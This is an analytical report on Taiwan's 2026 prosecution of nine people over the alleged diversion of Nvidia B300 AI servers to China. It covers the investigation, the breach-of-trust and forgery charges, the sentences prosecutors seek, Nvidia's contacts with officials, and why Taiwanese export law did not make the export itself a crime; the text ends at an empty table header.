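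An invoice for a service suits this kind of fraud because there are no goods to count. An accountant who sees a bill for consulting or support has to ask a manager whether anyone did the work, and here the general manager was allegedly one of the people taking the money. The four bills, which averaged under NT$10 million, would also have looked like ordinary costs of a server order worth tens of millions of dollars.

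According to 葉's report of the indictment, the three men allegedly divided NT$21,998,514 of the money among themselves. 葉 does not explain where the remaining NT$17,160,000 went.

Albatron's purchase and advance payment allegedly helped Flying Tiger get the servers. In the invoice matter, however, Albatron and its shareholders are the victims, which is why the three men face a separate charge under securities law. The NT$39 million is not part of the US$21.2 million, because it came from Albatron's own funds, not from the customers in China.

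## How investigators uncovered the case

The case began with a tip about drugs. Mirror Weekly and 三立新聞網 both trace it to a narcotics inquiry by Taiwan's Coast Guard, which polices smuggling on land as well as at sea. That inquiry led investigators to people who were exporting servers. They reached a manager at Nvidia about two months after the first arrests in May.

Mirror Weekly's version, which SETN carried in July, has the most detail. The Coast Guard's team in the port city of Keelung received information about drugs and began following several people, including a man named Wang. The officers found no drug dealing, but they noticed that the group's members drove luxury cars and had paid cash for an expensive home.

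*偵防分署115年第2季刑事案件偵查不公開檢討情形*, a quarterly review by the Coast Guard's investigation branch (海巡署偵防分署), supports part of this story. It lists a 21 May press release about the chips, whose title refers to anti-smuggling work and uses a mahjong expression for a lucky extra win. The Coast Guard therefore presented the chips as a bonus from another inquiry, although the title does not mention drugs.

### Who stopped the servers

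Reports credit customs, the Coast Guard or prosecutors with stopping the servers, but these accounts are mostly compatible. Prosecutors in Taiwan lead criminal investigations and direct the officers who carry out searches, so a Coast Guard raid and a prosecutors' raid can be the same event. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports that Keelung prosecutors directed the Coast Guard's Keelung brigade to search 12 locations on 20 May 2026, and that investigators seized 50 servers. A Coast Guard photograph shows servers in a Keelung warehouse on the same day.

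Customs officers, who decide whether goods may leave, asked for an export permit for the third delivery, according to reports of the indictment. Most likely, customs kept the servers in Taiwan, and the Coast Guard then seized them as evidence on the prosecutors' orders. The Coast Guard got much of the official credit. On 31 July the Central News Agency reported that the head of the Keelung team and another senior officer were about to be promoted after solving the case.

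It is unclear whether customs acted before the Coast Guard knew about the servers. If customs acted first, an ordinary export check worked, though only after 74 servers had gone. If the Coast Guard had warned customs about the shipment, the discovery depended on the drugs tip.

The number of servers seized is also uncertain. Reports from May and June give 50, but the indictment lists 56 that never left Taiwan. Prosecutors have not publicly explained the other six, which investigators may have found later or elsewhere. In an AFP report published by The Standard, *Taiwan probes alleged attempt to smuggle Nvidia chips to China*, a spokesman for the prosecutors said that some of the roughly 50 servers had already left the island. Focus Taiwan instead reported that 50 servers were seized and more than ten others had gone to Hong Kong, which fits the indictment better.

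Early reports also disagree about the hardware and its price. *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* calls the chips GB300s, an Nvidia product that combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, while the indictment refers to B300s. Focus Taiwan valued the servers at about NT$10 million each, while Mirror Weekly's figure of NT$700 million for 50 servers comes to NT$14 million each, or roughly US$440,000.

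### Three rounds of searches

| Searches | Places | People the court detained | Total detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 12 locations, including homes and offices in four cities | You, Wang and Chen, who headed or controlled companies | 3 |
| 29 June | 12 locations linked to Supermicro, Albatron and Chief Telecom | Lu of Albatron; Lin and Wang of Supermicro | 6 |
| 24 July | Chang's home and workplace | Chang of Nvidia | 7 |

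The seven surnames and jobs match seven of the nine people later indicted. You and Yu are two spellings of the same Chinese surname, so the three May suspects are almost certainly Yu of Chance See, Wang of Long Wins and Chen, the president of Flying Tiger. The other two defendants, Tsai of Chief Telecom and Ho of Quintai, are not on the list of detainees.

### May: the buyer and the exporters

Besides the servers, investigators found phones, computers, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million in the May searches. Prosecutors announced the case on 21 May and accused the three men of using false documents to export servers they knew the United States barred from China.

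葉 reports in *快訊／走私輝達晶片到中港澳 青雲主管、美超微2業務羈押禁見* that the suspects allegedly swapped goods and changed labels to support false customs declarations. Under such a scheme, a box would match its paperwork, but neither would match the server inside.

Prosecutors still knew little about where the servers had gone. Focus Taiwan reported that more than ten had reached Hong Kong through a third location, and that investigators were trying to find out whether any had continued to mainland China. Three months later, the indictment described 74 servers, with some shipped directly and others sent through Indonesia and Japan. The seized phones and account books could have provided much of this information, but the public accounts do not show which evidence led to which findings.

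The involvement of the May suspects could explain how the servers left Taiwan, but they were outsiders to Supermicro and Nvidia, whose checks should have kept them from buying so many. Supermicro (2026) said on 28 May that it had sold the 50 seized servers to an authorised reseller, and that someone had then acquired them from the reseller by deception. The company did not name the reseller, but the description fits Albatron, which investigators searched a month later.

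Supermicro also claimed that its work with the authorities had led to the three arrests and the seizure. This is hard to reconcile with the case's discovery through a drugs tip, unless the company helped later, for example by identifying the servers or providing sales records. Supermicro had good reason to stress its cooperation, since US prosecutors had charged its co-founder over other servers two months earlier.

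### June: the distributor, the data centre and Supermicro

In the June searches, investigators turned to how Flying Tiger had obtained the servers. They questioned four Supermicro sales employees, one manager from Albatron and one person from Chief Telecom, according to *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026). The person from Chief Telecom, probably Tsai, the only defendant from that company, was in hospital, so officers took a statement there.

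The investigation had also grown beyond the Coast Guard. According to 葉, those taking part included Keelung's criminal police and the Taipei office of the Investigation Bureau, the Justice Ministry's agency for serious crime. In the title of its 29 June press release, the Coast Guard credits all these agencies, along with the prosecutors, with catching insiders.

Lu, Lin and Supermicro's Wang were detained. Two other people, a second Supermicro employee named Wang and a woman named Chu, got bail of NT$100,000 and NT$50,000. The Taipei Times article by Lin, Yang and Chung places both at Chief Telecom, but 葉 identifies them as Supermicro sales staff, which matches 王's count of four Supermicro employees. Neither is among the nine defendants.

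Head prosecutor Huang Sheng said in June that nine people were under investigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Taiwan Raids Tech Firms in China AI Chip Smuggling Probe*. The August indictment also covers nine people, but not all the same ones. It adds Chang and Ho and leaves out the two people released on bail, who were apparently counted in the June figure.

Prosecutors also widened the list of suspected offences. In May they had concentrated on forged export documents, and in June they added breach of trust, which fits the allegation that employees acted against their own companies. The false customs papers now appeared to be the last step in a longer scheme that began with the order.

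Chief Telecom responded in a stock-exchange filing that it runs data-centre rooms and has no right to interfere with customers' equipment. This reasonably answers the claim that servers disappeared from its building, but it does not explain how one of the company's quotations came to be used in place of a lease.

王 reported that investigators searched Supermicro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei, and the Taipei Times article, citing a statement by the prosecutors, also reported a search of the company's offices. On 2 July, TechNews carried a statement from Supermicro that no government agency had searched its Taiwan office and that the week's events reflected its continuing cooperation. Officers might have collected material with the company's consent, which Supermicro would not call a search, but neither side has said so. The prosecutors' account is the stronger evidence because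 they ordered the operation and had less reason to play it down.

### July: Nvidia

Supermicro's sales staff could submit an order, but Nvidia had to release it. On 24 July, investigators searched Chang's home and workplace and questioned him. The court then approved his detention.

The prosecutors did not name Chang's employer when they announced this on 28 July. Mirror Media identified it as Nvidia, but the company would not confirm this to Reuters (Reuters, *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia replied that it sells mainly to well-known partners, which help it ensure that sales comply with US export rules. However, two of the people already in detention worked for one of those partners.

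Once Chang was a suspect, prosecutors had one at each company whose approval or help they say Flying Tiger needed. They could now allege that Nvidia's approval had depended on an insider, rather than on Supermicro's employees deceiving everyone at Nvidia.

### Detention without outside contact

Taiwanese prosecutors must ask a court to order pre-trial detention. The court must find a strong suspicion of a crime, a legal ground such as a risk of flight, and a need to hold the person. Prosecutors questioned the suspects overnight and applied to the Keelung District Court before dawn on 30 June. The court scheduled a hearing for five in the afternoon and approved all three detentions that night.

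The court also banned visits, letters and parcels, 葉 reports. Taiwanese courts can impose these restrictions to stop detainees from coordinating with others, but detainees can still see a defence lawyer. During an investigation, detention can last two months, with one extension of up to two more. The May suspects could therefore have stayed in custody until about late September, but prosecutors indicted them in August.

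Prosecutors argued that the June suspects might destroy evidence or collude with accomplices and witnesses. According to 葉, the court cited the risks of flight and collusion. In Chang's case, prosecutors cited the risks of flight, collusion and destruction of evidence.

Collusion was a serious concern because much of the case depends on what each person knew. For example, Lin could say whether Chang understood that the room at Chief Telecom was too small, and Chang could say what Lin had told him. If they agreed on a story first, their statements would be much weaker evidence.

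SETN's *美晶片通天走私！美國AI晶片台灣洗產地跨國走私 涉案集團3年狂賺百億* reports that several people in the June group had deleted phone conversations. This may have been a sign that suspects were already removing evidence, which would help justify detention, but it does not show what the messages contained. Copies might survive on the other person's phone, which is another reason to keep suspects from contacting each other.

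When it ruled on detention, the court had to decide only whether the suspicion was strong enough and the risks were real, not whether the suspects were guilty. It ruled before prosecutors had finished their investigation.

### American help and the New York case

The blog post *毒品案引出「7億AI晶片」走私鏈！美超微遭滲透、美方火速介入，台灣研擬修重法防堵* (dodobear, 2026) claims that the American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of a US embassy, gave the Keelung prosecutors intelligence and data on shipments abroad after the seizure. The post cites no source for this, and neither government has confirmed that US authorities gave Taiwan information for the case.

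Mirror Weekly reports only that the institute held a four-day seminar on export controls and invited Taiwanese officials. The seminar is evidence that the US government was interested in the problem, but not that it helped identify a suspect. In May, the prosecutors' spokesman said it was too early to know whether the case was connected to the US case.

None of the people detained in Keelung, including the three May suspects, is among the three whom US prosecutors charged in New York in March, although both cases involve Supermicro servers and false documents. The US Department of Justice named the New York defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Steven Chang was a Supermicro sales manager in Taiwan and a fugitive when the US charges became public. The Chang detained in Keelung in July is a different person, who worked for Nvidia.

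### The search for Chen

AFP reported that officers arrested three people on the day of the raids. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raids 12 locations in its first formal crackdown* describes prosecutors asking to detain them, but its headline adds to the confusion by referring to a hunt for "three fugitives". The Chen in that group was in custody, so he cannot be the Chen who allegedly ran Flying Tiger from behind the scenes.

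That second Chen, probably the company head for whom authorities have issued a warrant, is still a fugitive according to published accounts. They do not give his whereabouts or indicate whether he left Taiwan before or after the May searches. If he is in mainland China, Taiwan would need Beijing's cooperation to get him back. Taiwanese courts generally do not try absent defendants, so the man who allegedly made the most money from the sales may not face trial unless he returns or the police catch him.

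## The charges, the sentences sought and the defence

Focus Taiwan reports that the eight defendants in the server case are charged with breach of trust and document forgery, and that Lin, Lu and Ho are charged with aggravated breach of trust over Albatron's money. The judges have to decide what each defendant owed to the companies involved and what he knew. They do not have to rule on whether China was allowed to have the chips, because prosecutors did not charge anyone with the export itself.

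News reports name the offences but don't give article numbers, so the table lists the provisions of Taiwanese law that fit those names. The two forgery entries are less certain than the others because the Criminal Code contains several forgery offences.

| Offence | Provision | What the prosecutors have to prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of trust | Criminal Code, Article 342 | A person who handled another's affairs acted against his duties, meaning to gain unlawfully for himself or a third person or to harm the other, and caused a loss to the other's property or other interests | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$500,000, or both |
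| False entry in a business document | Criminal Code, Article 215; Article 216 for using the document | A person knowingly put something false into a document he made in the course of business, and this could harm the public or another person | Up to three years in prison, or a fine of up to NT$15,000 |
| Forging or altering a private document | Criminal Code, Article 210; Article 216 for using the document | A person made a document in someone else's name, or changed someone else's document, without authority, and this could harm the public or another person | Up to five years in prison |
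| Aggravated breach of trust | Securities and Exchange Act, Article 171 | A director, supervisor or manager of a company that issues securities acted against his duties or misappropriated its assets, for his own or a third person's benefit, and cost it at least NT$5 million | Three to ten years in prison, with a possible fine of NT$10 million to NT$200 million |

### Whose trust the defendants allegedly betrayed

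Breach of trust is an offence committed by someone who handles the affairs of another person or company, called the principal. An employee who checks an order for his employer is handling the employer's affairs. A customer buys on his own behalf, so he is not handling the seller's affairs, and if he breaks a promise to the seller, the seller's usual remedy is a civil claim.

Chang's principal was Nvidia. His superiors relied on him to find out whether the order met the company's conditions, so he had a duty to report truthfully. The prosecutors allege that he broke this duty when he emailed his superiors that the verification was complete, and again when he did not tell them that the buyer lacked funds and that the payment came from a Chinese source. His silence is harder to classify as a breach, because Supermicro reviewed the buyer's finances and Chang, as a manager working with partner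 firms, may have had no formal part in that review. Nvidia's internal procedures would show whether he had to pass on what he knew.

The duty is clearer in Lin's case. He handled the order for Supermicro and allegedly told the buyer how to get through Supermicro's review. His lawyers could argue that he did not act against his employer's wishes because the company wanted such sales, citing the US charges against its co-founder over other servers. They would need evidence about this order, and the argument would be weak if Lin had to hide the destination from his colleagues.

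Wang, the other defendant from Supermicro, did not handle the order. He allegedly found out about the Chinese sales during the second delivery and took a share of the profit. To convict him as an insider in his own right, the court would probably have to find that his job required him to report what he knew. Otherwise, the prosecutors can argue that he took part in Lin's offence because his silence allowed the third delivery to go ahead.

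Lu ran Albatron and allegedly had it advance money for a buyer that could not afford the order, putting Albatron's funds at risk. Tsai's employer, Chief Telecom, supplied the quotation that the group allegedly passed off as a lease. It is unclear from published accounts of the indictment whether prosecutors believe these two companies were also victims or believe Lu and Tsai helped betray Nvidia and Supermicro.

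### What Nvidia and Supermicro lost

The breach of trust charge is weakest on loss to the principal, which a completed offence requires. Supermicro was paid for the servers, which contained Nvidia's chips, so both companies appear to have benefited from the sale.

Article 342 covers losses to "property or other interests". Taiwan's Supreme Court has generally read "other interests" to mean economic interests broadly, including gains that the principal could have expected but did not get. A company can therefore suffer a loss even if the buyer paid in full, but prosecutors still have to identify the loss.

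According to Lee and Blanchard, in *Nine indicted over AI server exports*, the prosecutors accused the defendants of "increasing corporate compliance costs". A vendor that discovers a diversion has to pay lawyers, trace the goods and add new checks. Its accounts would show these costs, but they would be hard to link to this order, because the American charges against Supermicro's co-founder also gave the company reason to spend more on compliance from March 2026.

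The companies also faced a risk of American penalties. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction for an export violation, even if the government does not prove that the company knew about the violation. At an illustrative price of US$450,000 per server, the 74 servers would cost about US$33 million, so the fine could reach about US$67 million if the authorities held a vendor responsible. Reports on the indictment mention no such fine. The defence can argue that the company has faced only the risk of a penalty and has not yet lost anything.

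If the judges find a betrayal but no loss, they could still convict for attempted breach of trust, which is also a crime under Article 342. They may give a lower sentence for an attempt.

The prosecutors also said that the defendants severely damaged Taiwan's international image. Taiwan was not a principal in these sales, so this damage cannot count as the missing loss to a principal. It can still affect sentencing, because judges consider the harm an offence has done.

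### How people outside the two vendors can be guilty

Chen, the president of Flying Tiger, did not work for Nvidia or Supermicro and owed them no employee's duty. The same is true of Wang at Long Wins and Yu at Chance See. Article 31 of the Criminal Code can still make them liable. If an offence depends on a special position, someone without that position is also guilty if he commits the offence with a person who holds the position, or persuades or helps that person to commit it. The judge may then reduce the outsider's sentence.

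Under Article 31, Chen can be guilty of the same breach of trust as Lin if Lin betrayed his employer, Supermicro, and Chen knowingly worked with him. The prosecutors have to show that Chen understood Lin was acting against the company, which should not be difficult if Lin was coaching Flying Tiger on how to pass the review.

The breach of trust charge against the outsiders therefore depends on an insider having broken a duty. If the court acquits Chang but convicts Lin, the outsiders can still be guilty of breach of trust against Supermicro. If it finds that no insider broke a duty, only the forgery charge against them remains.

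Yu's position differs from Chen's because customs clearance came after Nvidia had released the order. Yu could have known that an export declaration was false without knowing how Flying Tiger had obtained the servers, and forgery fits that conduct better than breach of trust.

### Which documents were false

Taiwanese law distinguishes between falsifying who made a document and only including false information in it. Chen signed the end-user statement for his own company, so it was not forged in the everyday sense. Article 215 applies if the statement counts as a document he made in the course of business. A company president's declaration in support of a purchase probably does, though his lawyers could argue that Flying Tiger's real business did not include running servers.

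If the group only presented a genuine Chief Telecom quotation as a lease, they lied about what it was, but the document itself was authentic. Mirror Weekly, however, describes an altered power figure. Changing a number in another company's document without permission can be an offence under Article 210, which carries up to five years in prison. The defence would then want to know whether Tsai agreed to the change and whether he had the authority to agree to it.

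Forgery is easier to prove than breach of trust in one respect. The document only has to be capable of causing harm, so prosecutors do not need to quantify anyone's loss. But Article 215 requires actual knowledge that the entry was false, so a defendant who only suspected this when he passed on the document would have a defence.

Conviction on both charges may not lead to a longer sentence. When one act amounts to several offences, Taiwanese judges punish the offender under the most serious of them. This is probably why prosecutors describe five years as the legal maximum for defendants who face both charges.

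### The money from Albatron

The invoice case has few of these difficulties. Albatron paid about NT$39.2 million for services it allegedly never received, so its loss is that amount, nearly eight times the threshold for aggravated breach of trust. As Albatron's general manager, Lu held a position that the Securities and Exchange Act covers. Lin and Ho held no such position, so the prosecutors need Article 31 to charge them alongside him.

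AFP calls this charge embezzlement, while 葉 uses a Chinese term for "special breach of trust". Article 171 covers both, since it applies to managers who act against their duties or misappropriate company assets. Breach of trust fits the prosecutors' account better, because the three men allegedly got Albatron to pay out the money, whereas embezzlement normally means keeping something one already holds for someone else.

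### Why the reported sentences differ

News organisations have given the sentences sought as five years for four people, up to five years for seven people, and a maximum of six years. All of these are correct. 葉's list of the individual requests, sorted by defendant, shows why:

| Defendant | Sought over the servers | Sought over Albatron's money |
|---|---|---|
| Chang, Nvidia | 5 years | Not charged |
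| Lin, Supermicro | 5 years | 6 years |
| Wang, Supermicro | 5 years | Not charged |
| Wang, Long Wins | 5 years | Not charged |
| Tsai, Chief Telecom | 3 years | Not charged |
| Chen, Flying Tiger | 3 years | Not charged |
| Yu, Chance See | 1 year and 6 months | Not charged |
| Lu, Albatron | Leniency | Leniency |
| Ho, Quintai | Not charged | Leniency |

The count of four in PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, refers to the people for whom prosecutors want the maximum sentence, as does 王's count for the Central News Agency. AFP's count of seven adds Tsai, Chen and Yu. The six-year figure in 葉's headline applies only to Lin, and only to the money from Albatron.

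葉 identifies one of the four only as "W". The list fits the eight server defendants only if W is one of the two men named Wang. The Chen for whom prosecutors want three years must be Flying Tiger's president, because they have not indicted the fugitive Chen.

If the court convicted Lin on both counts and imposed the terms prosecutors requested, under the Criminal Code it would set a combined sentence between six years (the longer term) and eleven years (the two terms added together). The requests do not bind the judges, who can impose shorter or longer terms within the limits for each offence.

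The prosecutors want a longer sentence for Wang of Long Wins than for Chen, the president of Flying Tiger, which bought the servers. Wang allegedly found a Chinese buyer, and he attended the inspection. Chen signed the false statement, but the fugitive may have made the decisions at Flying Tiger. This could explain the difference, though the published accounts do not give the prosecutors' reasons. Article 31 would still allow the court to reduce Wang's sentence because he was an outsider.

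Besides imposing prison terms, the court can confiscate illicit proceeds and, if the original money is gone, collect an equivalent sum from the person who received it. It can do this even when it cannot try the offender, which matters because the fugitive Chen allegedly received much or all of the US$21.2 million. Any money returned to Albatron as the victim of the invoices would not be confiscated.

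### Why the prosecutors asked for leniency for Ho and Lu

Ho and Lu confessed and cooperated, and 葉 writes that they did so during the investigation. Under the Securities and Exchange Act, the court must reduce a defendant's sentence for aggravated breach of trust if he confesses at that stage and voluntarily hands over everything he gained.

The reduction of up to half could keep both men out of prison by lowering the minimum sentence from the usual three years to as little as 18 months. Taiwanese courts can suspend only prison sentences of two years or less. It is not clear whether Ho and Lu have handed over the money. Investigators seized about NT$39.3 million in the case, close to the NT$39.2 million Albatron paid, but 葉 does not identify whose money it was.

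Lu's confession could affect more than his own sentence. According to 王 and AFP, the two men admitted all the allegations against them, which in Lu's case include the server charges. Lu dealt with Lin, arranged Albatron's purchase and attended the inspection with Chang, so he could describe what the others knew, at least from what they said in front of him.

The other defendants will probably point out that Lu had good reason to tell the prosecutors what they wanted to hear. Under Taiwanese law, a court cannot convict on a confession alone, including a co-offender's, and has to look for other evidence that it is true. The other defendants can also question Lu in court if the prosecutors want to use his account against them.

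### What Chang knew

The prosecutors want the maximum sentence for Chang because of his role and his behaviour after the alleged offence. They wrote that he "demonstrated a clearly poor attitude", according to PBS NewsHour. 王 reports that Chang allegedly played down his part when prosecutors asked about the order and tried to blame others.

Judges may consider a defendant's attitude when they set a sentence, but it is poor evidence of guilt, because an innocent man in Chang's position would also say that his part was small and that others had deceived him. The prosecutors' description suggests that Chang contests the charges, although he has not publicly explained his defence in detail.

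Nvidia has defended its indicted manager. In August its spokesman Patrick Rutherford said only that the company would help the Taiwanese authorities resolve the allegations quickly. *Nvidia pressed Taiwan officials over its indicted manager* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November Nvidia had told Bloomberg it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort".

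Unusually, the company that Chang allegedly betrayed does not think he should have been charged. Prosecutors do not need Nvidia's agreement to bring the case, but they will find it hard to prove that he acted against his duties if Nvidia's managers testify that he did what the company expected of him. Supermicro, by contrast, has taken credit for the arrests of its two defendants.

The inquiry deserves some weight because Nvidia can read Chang's work email and knows what its approval process required. But Nvidia could not search the phones that investigators seized from people at other companies. It also has a strong interest in the outcome, because if one of its managers knowingly helped to divert the servers, US authorities could try to hold the company responsible for what he knew. Constantin's account gives no details of how Nvidia carried out the inquiry.

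Nvidia says there is no sign that Chang knew about the diversion, but it does not address the prosecutors' further allegation that he knew the data centre was inadequate and had the order approved anyway. Both claims could be true. Chang might have wanted to help a business partner close a large sale and persuaded himself that Flying Tiger would find more space later.

If Chang believed Flying Tiger was a genuine customer, the breach of trust charge would be difficult for the court to decide. He would have misled his superiors, but the offence also requires that he meant to harm Nvidia or to obtain an unlawful gain for himself or someone else, and he may not have intended either. Carelessness would not be enough, so much depends on whether he also knew about the Chinese money.

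Several kinds of evidence could settle the matter:

- The full text of Chang's email, and of the questions he was answering, would show whether he specifically told his superiors that the site had enough power or only that a visit had taken place.
- Messages between Chang and Lin from before the approval could show whether they discussed a Chinese buyer. Messages from 2026 would be less useful, because Nvidia had already released the order.
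- The Nvidia employees who attended the inspection without knowing of the scheme could describe how Chang behaved there, for example whether he discouraged questions about the room.
- Bank records could show whether he gained anything. 王 and 葉, in their reports on the indictment, describe how people at Supermicro profited but mention no payment to Chang. A gain for Flying Tiger would be enough in law, but without a payment the prosecutors need another explanation for why he took the risk.

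The account of whom Chang worked with has also changed. In July, 三立新聞網 reported that he was suspected of conspiring with Supermicro's Wang and privately issuing false documents to get the servers out of Taiwan. In the August account, Lin contacted Chang, and Wang joined only during the second delivery. Reporters may have confused the two Supermicro managers, or the investigators may have learned more. If the prosecutors' filings contain the earlier version, Chang's lawyers can ask why it changed.

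### Nvidia's approach to officials and to TSMC

Bloomberg reported in November, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia representatives had also told Taiwanese political officials that they disputed the charges and saw no good reason to investigate Chang. According to 張柏源 (2026), in *員工走私AI晶片至中國遭逮捕起訴 輝達「私下求助台灣官員、台積電遭拒」*, the officials replied that they could not intervene in a judicial process that the Keelung prosecutors were handling.

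Nvidia gave a different account of the contacts, saying it had dealt with the authorities as any company would, to provide information they had asked for and to look after its employee. A spokesman for the Keelung prosecutors said his office knew nothing about Nvidia's contacts with the government. Constantin notes that it is unclear which request Nvidia meant. Another agency may have asked for something, but the prosecutors were the ones who needed evidence about Chang.

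The company could help him more directly by giving the results of its inquiry to the prosecutors or his lawyers. Taiwanese prosecutors can withdraw an indictment before closing arguments in the first trial if they conclude that they should not have brought it, but politicians cannot. Telling officials that a charge is mistaken is not improper, but an official who then pressured the prosecutors would be interfering in a criminal case. Bloomberg's sources describe officials who refused to get involved.

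Nvidia also asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of its chips, for advice on the criminal case, but TSMC declined to get involved. Nvidia has no director of government relations in Taiwan and had only recently advertised the job, which may explain why it turned to a supplier. TSMC later declined to comment to Bloomberg. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs did not respond.

Constantin compares the episode with one in Washington, where Nvidia's general counsel called a Commerce Department official about an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. The department later paused the inquiry, though that does not prove the call caused the pause. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In Taiwan, the approach had no visible effect on the case.

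### The case before the Keelung District Court

張柏源 reported on 16 November 2026 that the case was before the district court. No hearing dates, formal pleas or judgment had been reported by early December. Ho and Lu confessed during the investigation, and either man could still change his account in court.

A case like this normally begins with preparatory hearings. The judges ask each defendant whether he admits the charges, then settle which facts are in dispute and which evidence they will examine. These hearings should give the first clear picture of the defence, particularly for Tsai, Yu and the two Wangs, whose answers to the charges are largely unknown. Taiwanese courts can use a shorter procedure for defendants who plead guilty, but not for offences with a minimum sentence of three years, so Ho and Lu would go through a full trial over Albatron's money even if they pleaded guilty.

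It is also unclear who is still in custody. Seven of the nine defendants were detained during the investigation. When prosecutors file charges, they hand detained suspects over to the court, and judges decide again whether to hold them or release them on bail. The press has not reported that decision or any later one. Bloomberg could not reach Chang for comment in November, but that does not prove he was in detention.

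Detention rules give some idea of the timetable. A court can initially hold a defendant for three months, then extend detention by up to two months at a time. If the offence carries a maximum sentence of ten years or less, the court can grant up to three extensions before the first judgment. If the judges kept any of the seven in custody in late August, they had to decide on a first extension in late November and could hold those defendants until about late May 2027.

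Either side can appeal to the Taiwan High Court, whose judgment is usually final for ordinary breach of trust. The Albatron charge can go on to the Supreme Court, so the case over the invoices could last longer than the case against Chang.

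## Why the export itself was not charged

Prosecutors charged the server defendants with breach of trust and document forgery because no export offence applied. AFP reports that sending the servers to China broke US rules but is not a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan has its own export controls, and people who export certain goods to certain destinations without a permit can go to prison for up to five years, but that penalty does not cover servers sent to China.

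### Which goods need a permit

The *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), administered by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, lets companies export freely unless a specific restriction applies. Under the ministry's *Regulations Governing Export of Commodities* (2023), a registered firm does not need a licence to export goods that are not on the list of restricted exports.

Under Article 13 of the Act, companies need a permit to export strategic high-tech commodities, a category of goods with possible military uses. Exporters must also declare truthfully what the goods are for and who will use them.

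A product can belong to this category because its type is on a ministry list. The ministry keeps one list of military goods, another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and extra lists for a few countries such as Iran and Russia.

An unlisted product can also need a permit because of who is buying it. The ministry's notice *戰略性高科技貨品種類* (2022) extends the controls to any export that might help someone develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. A sale to a company on the ministry's entity list automatically falls under this rule. For other sales, warning signs include a customer with almost no business history, a freight company named as the final recipient, and unusual routes or labels.

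In June 2025 the ministry added the Chinese technology company Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, to the entity list. Taiwanese firms now need a permit to export to them, as DIGITIMES reported in *Taiwan imposes new export controls on products sold to Huawei, SMIC*.

To get a permit, an exporter applies to the ministry's International Trade Administration with the transaction papers and an official certificate or written assurance of how the goods will be used. Under the *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), a permit normally lasts six months. If the goods came from a country that requires its own approval for re-export, the exporter must also submit that approval. A US licence can therefore already be a condition of a Taiwanese permit, but only for goods that need a permit.

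Customs officers look for controlled goods leaving without a permit. Since February 2024 they have been able to consult a database of past technical appraisals by the Industrial Technology Research Institute, according to a 2026 record from the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. Exporters unsure about a product can ask the institute to appraise it.

### Prison for some destinations, fines for the others

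Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act makes it a crime to send strategic high-tech commodities to a restricted area without a permit. The offender faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500), or both. If employees commit the offence in the course of their work, the court also fines the company. The trade administration must then suspend the exporter from trading for one month to one year, or cancel its registration.

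The restricted areas are Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and mainland China. But the ministry's notice restricts China only for 12 kinds of semiconductor wafer-making equipment, such as lithography and etching machines. For any other strategic commodity, China counts as an unrestricted area. *出口管制政策與企業因應策略*, a January guide for exporters from Ernst & Young's Taiwan firm (2026), describes the same exception.

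Sending controlled goods to an unrestricted area without a permit is an administrative violation under Article 27-2 and carries no prison sentence. The trade administration can fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend it from trading for up to a year, or cancel its registration.

The government created this exception deliberately. Shih (2012), in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*, reported that the government was about to drop criminal liability for exporting listed goods to China without a permit, except for the 12 kinds of equipment. Until then, employees of the exporting firm risked up to five years in prison. The change came a decade before the United States restricted advanced AI chips, so officials had no reason to consider its effect on AI servers.

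### Whether a B300 server is on the list

The available evidence suggests that B300 servers are not on Taiwan's export control list. In October 2026 the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed a plan to add AI servers and advanced chips to the list, according to the Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). The previous revision added 18 items, which the Taipei Times (2025) described as advanced 3D printing equipment, semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. It took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei*, shortly before the alleged second delivery in March.

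A server could still be on the list because of its computing speed, whatever its use. Taiwan adopted the European Union's dual-use list in 2009, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, a page by the US export-control agency BIS. The EU list covers digital computers that exceed 70 weighted teraflops, a measure based on how many trillion calculations a machine can do per second at 64-bit precision. Scientists need that precision for simulations, but AI models mostly use far less.

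Nvidia cut the B300's 64-bit performance to make room for lower-precision AI work. Nvidia lists about 10 teraflops for a board of eight B300s and 296 for a board of eight older B200s. The EU formula multiplies these figures by 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the type of processor, so the B300 board scores at most 9 and the B200 board at least 89. If Taiwan uses the same limit, the B200 server needs a permit, but the B300 server does not need one under this entry, even though it is better for AI.

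This does not rule out every other entry, such as those for encryption equipment. Customs officers also asked for an export permit when they stopped the third delivery, so they apparently thought one might be necessary. They may have been suspicious of the buyer or the paperwork rather than the type of server, but public accounts of the indictment do not give their reason.

The uncertainty affects whether Flying Tiger could be fined, but not whether anyone could go to prison for the export. Even if the B300 server is a listed good, it is not one of the 12 kinds of equipment for which China is a restricted area.

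The Next Web claims that Europe has a similar gap because the EU's dual-use list does not cover advanced AI accelerators. That may be true of the B300, but not of all AI hardware, since a B200 server exceeds the EU's limit for computers.

### One server, three buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese company has one B300 server and three possible customers: an ordinary company in China, Huawei, and an Indonesian firm that wants to resell it. The table shows what the company has to do under current rules, and what would probably change under the ministry's plan to control AI servers.

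| Buyer | Permit needed today | Penalty today for exporting without a required permit | Probable position under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
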